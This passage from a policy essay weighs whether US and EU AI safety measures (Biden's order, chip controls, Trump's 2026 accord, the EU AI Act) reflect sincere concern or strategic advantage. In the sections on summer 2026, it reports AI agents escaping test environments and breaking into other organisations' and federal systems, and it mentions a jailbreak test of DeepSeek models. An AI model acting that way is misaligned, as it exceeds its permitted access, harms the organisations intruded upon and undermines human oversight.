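By then safety and rivalry were closely linked in US policy. The 2023 order had given the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The department's report came out on 26 April 2024, and the introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites it as a reason for the new controls. The introduction also quotes the 2018 export control law, under which national security "requires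 that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. That law let officials try to prevent a catastrophe and stay ahead at the same time.

### Containment or safety

Chinese officials have long accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to contain China. Some American lawyers nearly agree about the effect of the controls. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes a multiyear effort to "impede the indigenous development" of computing power in China and other countries seen as threats. In early 2024, an audience member asked Sullivan whether Washington had been candid enough with Beijing about how its measures harmed China. According to The Intellectual, a Chinese-language publication, he replied that officials were trying to be more open about the measures, and that the two countries did not entirely agree on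 the line between economics and national security.

Strategic motives persuasively explain the chip controls but not the safety warnings. Officials announced the first controls almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly anyone in government was talking about extinction, and Sullivan had already said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead. They did not need to claim that AI was dangerous to justify containing China's military. The charge that safety concerns served a strategy is stronger for 2025, when the restrictions spread from China to most of the world and officials relied more on the danger of weapons in the hands of non-experts.

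Some details of the Diffusion Rule support the strategic explanation. Poland and Switzerland were not among the eighteen allies, though neither posed an obvious risk of terrorists training a frontier model there. Governments could double their limit to 100,000 chips by aligning their export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. This was a more direct way to influence other countries' technology policy than to prevent someone from designing a pathogen. The White House also wrote that it was essential for the world's AI to run "on American rails".

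The reply is that limiting access to chips is itself a safety measure. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and which officials can count. Restricting them reduces the number of groups that could build a dangerous model or lose control of one. It also gives the leading country more time, because a developer is more likely to spend six months on testing if its lead is two years rather than two months. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a state far enough ahead will sometimes pause even while its rival races.

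This is a serious argument, but it depends on what the leader does with the time, and Sullivan did not plan to slow down. In the 2024 speech he presented a national security memorandum that directed agencies to adopt the newest AI systems quickly. He also argued that good safety standards would help the country "move faster", just as they had let trains run at higher speeds. The controls may have made the world safer, but if safety had been their main purpose, one would expect some matching limit on how fast American companies could develop AI.

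The Biden administration discussed AI risks with China. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, trace the talks from an agreement between Biden and President Xi Jinping in November 2023 to a first official meeting in Geneva six months later. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, call the results modest. The nuclear agreement changed little for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required human involvement in any decision to use the weapons. Still, the administration had no need to hold the talks if it only wanted to contain China.

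### The six tests and the revocation

The United States' willingness to accept the cost of chip controls is weak evidence of whether officials feared AI itself. The controls cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets, and the company publicly opposed the Diffusion Rule. Officials accepted that loss because they feared a stronger Chinese military, as they had said all along.

The safety order did better on the own-firms test than on the cost test, since its reporting duty applied first to American developers. It also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models that could aid cyberattacks, so foreign developers would have been covered too. The rules on model weights were stricter abroad than at home. The Diffusion Rule set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad, while the order only required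 developers at home to report how they protected theirs. Export law explains some of the difference, because it gives officials little power over what companies do inside the country.

The order's coverage of deception and self-copying is the best evidence of concern about loss of control, while the chip caps on friendly countries are the hardest measure to explain by safety. The timing is consistent with both sincerity and strategy, because the order followed new evidence about AI's abilities as well as an invitation to Bletchley. Private evidence is scarce, since the public cannot request Biden's presidential records until 2030 and classified papers will take longer. Judging by the public record, the administration would probably have required some reporting even without a strategic gain, because the requirement imposed little burden and officials were worried about misuse. It would have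 restricted chip exports to China even if nobody had worried about AI escaping control.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to "immediately review" everything the government had done under it (Federal Register (2025)). Agencies had already completed most of their tasks, according to Camp and Bachman, but the revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. Commerce had proposed a permanent version of that duty in September 2024 but never finished it. Commerce also said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told staff not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)), so companies never had to comply with its main requirements. The 2022 and 2023 export controls stayed in place, though Trump later allowed some sales of restricted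 chips.

The revocation is poor evidence about Biden's sincerity, but it shows that the reporting duty had committed the United States to little. Foreign governments that copied the duty could not count on the United States to keep it, and American companies knew that one election could end it. In London, Harris had called on Congress to pass AI safety laws "swiftly", but Republicans controlled the House, and no law making the duty permanent came close to passing.

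The voluntary testing agreements proved more durable. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running, in renegotiated form, under an institute the new administration had renamed. They survived because both the companies and a president hostile to Biden's order still found them useful, so either side could still withdraw.

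## The United States under Trump: from rejecting safety talk to the 2026 accord

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed one that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, published in the Federal Register, gave officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. For the next year and a half, the administration openly tried to shape other countries' AI rules. It also dismissed the warnings about AI risk that critics see as a cover for such efforts. In September 2026, after AI models had broken into outside computer systems, Trump signed a safety accord with six companies.

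### Shaping standards without talk of extinction

Vice President JD Vance set out the new position at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted protection from competitors. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials complained that the text did too little about security, while Vance wanted international rules that would not hold the technology back.

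In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to ensure American "dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Critics make much the same accusation against governments that warn of extinction as he made against earlier officials.

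That September the center published tests of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may well be sound, but they are weak evidence of motive, because a government worried about security would want to make them and they also helped to sell American models.

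The plan Trump had ordered appeared in July 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it called for removing "onerous regulations" that hindered American leadership. It also proposed exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. Officials included some safety work, such as evaluating frontier models for national security risks and funding research into how models reach their outputs, but they did not warn of extinction.

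Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying "we totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted by Common Dreams). But the administration did not give up global influence. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that the summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, which was close to what the administration wanted.

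This record fits poorly with the theory that governments warn of extinction to gain control of standards. Washington stopped giving the warnings and sought that control more openly than before. The theory could still be true of other countries. The United States has the largest AI companies and can spread its practices by selling products, whereas Britain has to persuade people.

### Selling chips to China

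The administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop Biden's Diffusion Rule, but it was less consistent about China.

| Date | Decision | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet earlier limits | The chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales can resume, and Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 percent of the revenue | Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology |
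| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the H200, with 25 percent going to the government | Sales support American jobs and leadership |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department reviews H200 licences case by case, subject to a volume cap and outside testing | The conditions protect national security and supply at home |

In July 2025 Lutnick defended the H20 sales by saying that China would not get America's best chips, or even its second or third best. Five months later Trump approved sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation and roughly six times as powerful as the H20. On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China, and called the network a threat to national security.

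The sales are evidence against a strong fear of AI, and against the idea that Trump puts containing China above everything else. An administration that expected a few thousand more chips to help someone build an uncontrollable model, or a decisive weapon, would be unlikely to accept a quarter of the revenue in exchange. There is still a serious case for the sales. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which would use the revenue to improve its own chips. A Chinese industry that relies on American hardware and software also gives Washington something to withhold later. But this case rests mainly on seeing AI as a market in which the seller wants to keep its customers.

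### The order Trump would not sign in May

By the spring of 2026, officials were worried enough about AI-enabled cyberattacks to draft an order giving the government access to new models before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune (2026)).

Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The scheme is voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the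 order as the administration's latest attempt to encourage innovation while addressing fears about cyberattacks.

Unlike Australia in the salmon dispute, Trump explained his decision. He said he had rejected the draft because of the US lead over China, and did not argue that 30 days would be enough to test a model. This shows how he weighed delay against competition when nobody had yet forced him to act, though it doesn't prove that 90 days were necessary.

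The order nevertheless created some real safety work. It set up classified benchmarks for AI models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still opened by praising the United States for refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House also promised to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect computer systems from attack.

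### September to December 2026

Over the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents that summer (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September, the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month drew more public attention to the risk of extinction.

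Trump at first dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, calling them a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Later that month President Xi Jinping visited the United States. Then, on 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

That morning he had promised not to "stifle" AI and had unveiled an AI-powered website for federal services (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that he also supported building more data centres. Trump presented safety and faster growth as belonging together.

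The same day, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Until Congress acts, the new term has the old legal meaning, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. Politico called the order an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

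The new name does not make AI safer. It may also confuse the debate over superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. If a chatbot that answers tax questions also counts as "super intelligence", it becomes harder to explain what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit. Kamala Harris had similarly blurred the meaning of "existential", although she wanted to draw attention to more kinds of harm.

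On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

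Trump's language had softened by then. "Sometimes it might be too super", he said of AI on 4 December, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Neither these remarks nor the word "hoax" committed the government to anything, so the accord and its deadlines are better evidence of whether its concern is sincere.

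### What the companies signed

The accord fills one page, followed by a page of signatures. Besides Trump, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

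- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensuring that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that companies fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
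- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. The first layer covers models in training as well as those on sale. Including systems that the public never uses suggests a worry about losing control. This scope also closely matches the summer's incidents, several of which began in test environments.

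The other three layers depend on how good the first one is. An auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are strict enough, so a company with weak controls that worked as intended could pass. None of the four layers gives the government a role, so officials would not receive the audit reports or have any power to delay a model.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A Newsweek commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), replied that morality was perhaps the last thing people associated with corporate boardrooms. The promise constrains the companies only if customers, investors and voters would punish them for breaking it, which they cannot easily do when only a board committee knows about the failure.

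The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Amodei, who had recently argued in an essay for slowing frontier development, and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". Zuckerberg added that the companies wanted to give the public and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules, sounded more satisfied, saying that thanks to Trump the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

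### Incidents, deregulation or primacy

The simplest explanation is that the incidents alarmed the White House. The clause about hacking would make little sense without them, and Trump signed within weeks of the reports about federal websites. Intrusions into the government's own systems are also harder to dismiss than a scientist's forecast. Without the summer's incidents, Trump probably would not have signed an accord like this one in September.

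But the incidents do not explain why compliance is voluntary. Basu describes the accord as a way to make industry self-regulation Washington's response to the failures. The accord fits a longer effort to protect AI companies from binding rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, and the White House later proposed a national framework, which had not become law as of July (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026)). At the September event Vance again favored working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If the accord was partly meant to avoid legislation, we would expect officials to cite it now as a reason for Congress to wait. Trump's remark of 19 November is some evidence of this, though he was speaking to foreign leaders.

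Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) offers another explanation, that the administration can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American technological primacy as a matter of national security. This fits Trump's reason for rejecting the May draft and the White House's September request to withhold new models from Britain's institute. It fits the chip sales less well, since a government determined to stay ahead of China would be reluctant to sell it H200s.

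These explanations are compatible. The incidents best explain the accord's timing and the dangers it lists, while the wish to avoid binding rules better explains its form. The pursuit of primacy matters most in explaining why the accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop more capable models.

### Talks with Beijing

Trump's dealings with China also show the extent of his concern. After he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the Treasury Secretary announced the planned protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. A government entirely indifferent to catastrophe would have had less reason to propose the protocol, but it would benefit both countries without requiring either to slow its own development.

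Xi's visit in September gave the two leaders another opportunity. A few days later, however, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected those calls despite progress at the summit. A sincere leader might do the same out of distrust, as Oppenheimer did in 1947, but Trump's other remarks suggest that he was also protecting the American lead in AI.

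Trump says that the United States is far ahead. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, such a lead should leave room for some delay, but Trump has used it as a reason not to slow down. This suggests that he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or that he doubts the lead is as large as he says.

### Whether reluctance makes a government more believable

The administration does poorly on the cost test. The accord requires no significant public spending, and the companies pay for their own auditors. The government also took a share of the revenue from chip sales, though its own prosecutors had treated such sales as dangerous when smugglers made them. The administration does not do much better on the own-firms test. All six signatories are American, but they accepted duties that nobody can enforce, while the administration was trying to shield them from state and foreign laws.

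The accord addresses cyberattacks and models that escape from test environments fairly well. It addresses extinction much less well, since nothing in the four layers would stop a company from building a model it could not control. The timing favours sincerity more than it did under Biden, because the incidents came before the accord and Trump had publicly resisted acting on the broader danger. The most useful evidence would be the advice Trump received between 14 and 29 September, but nobody outside the administration has seen it.

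Persistence is harder to score, because Trump moved towards safety policy instead of abandoning it. A government that has long denied a risk may deserve more trust when it finally acts. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi formalized this idea in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). In their model, voters cannot see all the information a leader has, but if he adopts a policy he is known to dislike, they can infer that circumstances probably demanded it.

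Invented probabilities can illustrate this. Suppose a president who has always favoured AI safety would sign an accord with probability 0.9 if the incidents had really alarmed his officials, and 0.6 if they had not. His signature would multiply the odds that they were really alarmed by 1.5. A president who dislikes safety policy might sign with probability 0.3 if his officials were alarmed and 0.05 if they were not, so his signature would multiply those odds by six.

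The inference fails if the reluctant president had another reason to sign. Trump signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when a backlash against data centres was forcing candidates across the country to take positions on AI, according to *Media Monitor*. If electoral pressure raised the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2, his signature would only double the odds of alarm. The accord would then be weak evidence of alarm, even though he had recently spoken of a hoax.

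The deadlines of 3 December are more informative, because the White House announced them a month after the election. If the accord had been only a campaign gesture, officials could have let people forget it. They may still have wanted to prevent a law in the new Congress, so the deadlines do not prove concern either.

### What the deadlines can show

Companies should find it easy to meet most of the requirements due in December. Several signatories already had safety teams, and hiring an auditor costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Meeting the deadline is therefore close to a hoop test. If a company missed it and the White House did nothing, that would badly damage the claim that the accord binds anyone. If all six met it, outsiders would still need to know whether the auditors could examine models in training and whether anyone beyond the board would read their findings.

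The January standards matter more because they could set out how to judge whether a company's controls are good enough, which the accord does not do. Officials could base the standards on what the six companies already do, which would require no changes from the companies and help them resist stricter rules. Or they could require a developer to hold back a model that fails a test, even if a competitor is about to release its own.

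Strict standards would not remove the strategic motive. The six companies supply customers worldwide, so their internal controls could become the practice that foreign regulators and buyers expect. Washington would then gain, through a safety policy, some of the influence over international standards that it asked for in 2025. Observers could separate concern from advantage only once the standards hurt an American company, for instance if an auditor found a fault just before a profitable release. If the White House supported a delay even with a Chinese competitor close behind, it would be giving up the lead that Trump refused to risk in May.

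## The European Union: the AI Act and its reach beyond Europe

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union has a law, the AI Act, that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them and lets officials fine those who don't. The EU also has a long record of writing rules that companies follow outside Europe. Its critics therefore suspect that the AI Act exists to hold back foreign competitors and export European rules in the name of safety.

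### A product safety law meets ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on European rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required companies to check "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, before selling them. A model with many possible uses fitted none of these categories. EU governments began to address this gap in 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament went further and voted in June 2023 for separate duties on foundation models.

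In her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September, von der Leyen (2023) read out the extinction statement and then called the AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world". In the same few minutes, she proposed a global scientific panel on AI, opened Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups and called for minimum global standards. Critics could point to how closely the speech tied the warning to Europe's strategic gain.

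But the EU wanted to influence other countries' AI rules before the warning about extinction. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for digital policy, presented the 2021 draft by saying that "the EU is spearheading the development of new global norms", and that draft had nothing to do with extinction. Officials later needed to cover general-purpose models, because a law that ignored ChatGPT would have been a poor template for other countries.

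The final Act came into force in August 2024. It uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could do widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act treats catastrophe as one kind of harm among several. Recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, lists discriminatory bias alongside weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

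Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

The Act's first article lists the smooth working of the internal market before health and safety. The sequence is weak evidence of motive, because the EU has no general power to legislate on dangerous technology and used its power over the internal market instead, much as Biden's lawyers relied on the Defense Production Act.

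### How European rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules become global practice without a treaty. She argues that it requires five things: a large market, strict rules, officials able to enforce them, customers who cannot easily move away, and a product that is costly to make in several versions.

The last condition largely determines whether a company applies a European rule worldwide. Suppose keeping a separate European version of its product would cost a company €30 million a year, and applying the European rule everywhere else would cost only €10 million. The company will follow the rule worldwide, although no other government has asked it to. If applying the rule elsewhere would cost €50 million in lost sales, the company will keep two versions.

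For AI, this suggests that testing rules should spread more easily than limits. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, the same tests can cover other markets at almost no extra cost. But if a rule delays a model in Europe, the company can release it elsewhere first. Developers have delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU, a sign that they sometimes do this.

Bradford argues that the effect began largely as a by-product of building a single European market. Officials have since learned to advertise it. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Once the EU has passed a law, it needs to do almost nothing more to gain this influence, which offsets some of the law's disadvantages.

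So far the AI Act has influenced rules outside Europe less than officials hoped. The South Korean, Chinese and American texts that set a compute threshold near 10²⁶ use the American figure, not Europe's.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

On 1 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. Nine days later, France and Germany asked negotiators to take the proposed rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, and the Parliament's team ended the meeting early. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, the two governments, with Italy's backing, argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral.

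Mistral, a Paris start-up, was then a few months old. Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, had just announced about $500 million in funding, and its backers included SAP and Bosch. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, notes that Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron and his digital minister until the year before, led Mistral's lobbying.

The three governments set out their alternative in an informal paper leaked to Euractiv (2023). An official in the Parliament called it "a declaration of war". The table compares their alternative with the other positions and the final law.

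| | Duties for the most capable models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council | Attack tests before release, outside audits afterwards | Binding |
| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct | Sanctions only after systematic breaches |
| Commission compromise, November 2023 | Documentation and official monitoring | Binding |
| Final Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Fines, from August 2026 |

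France and Germany saw the model rules as a threat to their own companies, though they had more reason than anyone to support rules designed to hurt American ones. This is strong evidence that the rules did not originate in protectionism. It is also evidence that the three governments' fear of catastrophe, if they had any, was weaker than their hopes for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. They may have believed in the danger and trusted codes of conduct to deal with it, but governments that are really worried do not usually ask for rules without penalties.

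However, industry had interests on both sides. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argued that dropping the rules would shift compliance and liability costs from a few model developers to the thousands of smaller companies and public agencies that build on their models. Most European businesses buy AI models rather than make them, so binding duties on developers could benefit European industry as a whole. The Parliament's position looks more like conviction, because its members resisted the three largest member states and risked being blamed for sinking the Act. But many members cared as much about copyright and discrimination as about catastrophe.

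In December the three governments accepted binding duties for models above the threshold, which no Mistral model was yet close to reaching. Within days Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced. Mistral's supporters had presented it as Europe's independent champion, but in February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament felt misled.

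### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and the Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission's new AI Office appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write it, and nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. On 18 July it issued guidelines on which companies the duties cover, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the duties began to apply on 2 August.

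Under the code's safety chapter, developers must assess four dangers in every model with systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must set in advance their own limit on acceptable risk, to which the AI Office can object, and hold back any model that exceeds it. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. The clause on self-copying, like the similar one in Biden's order, suggests that its drafters took loss of control seriously.

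Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

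Most of the American companies that would supposedly suffer signed the code, while Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked that same month for a two-year pause in the Act. This is an odd pattern for a protectionist scheme. But the American companies may have signed only because the code required little change, since several American laboratories already had safety frameworks much like the one it requires.

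The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have had little part in this. The code is meant to substitute for European standards on general-purpose models until those exist, but the bodies' AI committee has concentrated on high-risk systems and missed its 2025 deadline even for those. If officials had mainly wanted to exploit Europe's organisational strength in standards, they would have been unwise to give the rules on catastrophic risk to a temporary panel that included several North Americans.

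### Who is above the line

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk. Most of them are American or Chinese. A neutrally worded law can still burden mainly foreign companies, which is why the trade judges in the salmon dispute asked whether similar dangers received similar treatment. One can also ask whether the AI Act treats models near its threshold alike when they pose similar risks.

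A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six times the number of parameters (a model's weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. A day later Mistral released Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters. It would be over the threshold if Mistral had trained it on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens, but the company has not published how many it used. *High-impact / systemic risk (AI Regulation)* (2026), an unsigned compliance guide, lists Mistral Large 2 among the models covered but shows no calculation.

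Europe's best developer therefore risked crossing the threshold within months of the deal. If European negotiators had used the American figure of 10²⁶, Mistral would have needed about 136 trillion tokens to reach it, and they could have regulated OpenAI and Google while leaving Mistral alone for years. On the own-firms test, their choice of a lower threshold is some of the best evidence in the EU's favour.

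The threshold fits the risk less well. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet it matched much more expensive Western models on many benchmarks. The Act allows for this problem in Recital 111, under which computation is only one approximation of what a model can do, the threshold should be adjusted regularly, and the Commission can designate a model below it as equally risky. If officials used that power only against Chinese models, they could again be accused of protectionism.

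The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where losing control might matter most. The EU treaties leave defence to the member states, so this exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's powers more than its level of concern about AI.

### Delays for industry and money for computing

When the European companies asked for a pause in July 2025, a Commission spokesperson replied that there would be "no stop the clock". In November the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk rules, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It said consultations during the year had "revealed implementation challenges" (European Commission), the most obvious being the missing standards.

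The talks broke down in 2026, before the high-risk rules were due to apply that August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* attributes the collapse to a plan, backed by Germany, to let makers of machinery and medical devices follow their own sectors' rules instead of the AI Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* quotes Siemens, which wanted an end to "double regulation", and the Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei, who feared "twelve separate compliance logics". Industry eventually got more time. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, some users of high-risk systems must start assessing the effects on people's rights on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

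The delay did not apply to the duties for models with systemic risk. One explanation is that officials considered catastrophe too serious to postpone. Another is that European manufacturers were paying for the high-risk rules, while American developers were paying for most of the others. Both fit the facts, but the first is slightly more likely because keeping the model rules risked American tariffs. In August 2025 Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

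The Commission is also funding the infrastructure to build large models. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by November 2026 the plan had grown to seven sites and about €30 billion, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one site could train a model past the systemic-risk threshold in about three days. Governments can consistently subsidise a technology and regulate it, as they do with nuclear power. But the plan will make the own-firms test stronger, because the Commission may one day have to investigate a model it helped to pay for.

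In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) called kickstarting the economy "our number one priority". In the same speech she gave her starkest warning about AI since 2023, about hacking and self-improving models, and offered to bring the leading American laboratories together to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, note that she treated European AI as essential to independence in 2025 but said in 2026 that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it.

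That makes the warning easier to give, since a region that has stopped trying to lead loses little if the leaders slow down. Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, told Soares and Jahangir that it was ironic to praise guardrails while working with the technology industry to deregulate.

### Agents that escaped from tests

The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules began on 2 August 2026. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

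During the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed its own intrusions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, within weeks the Commission used its new powers for the first time and sent leading developers questions about security and safety. It also sent a large number of questions about copyright, one of many other interests the Act serves.

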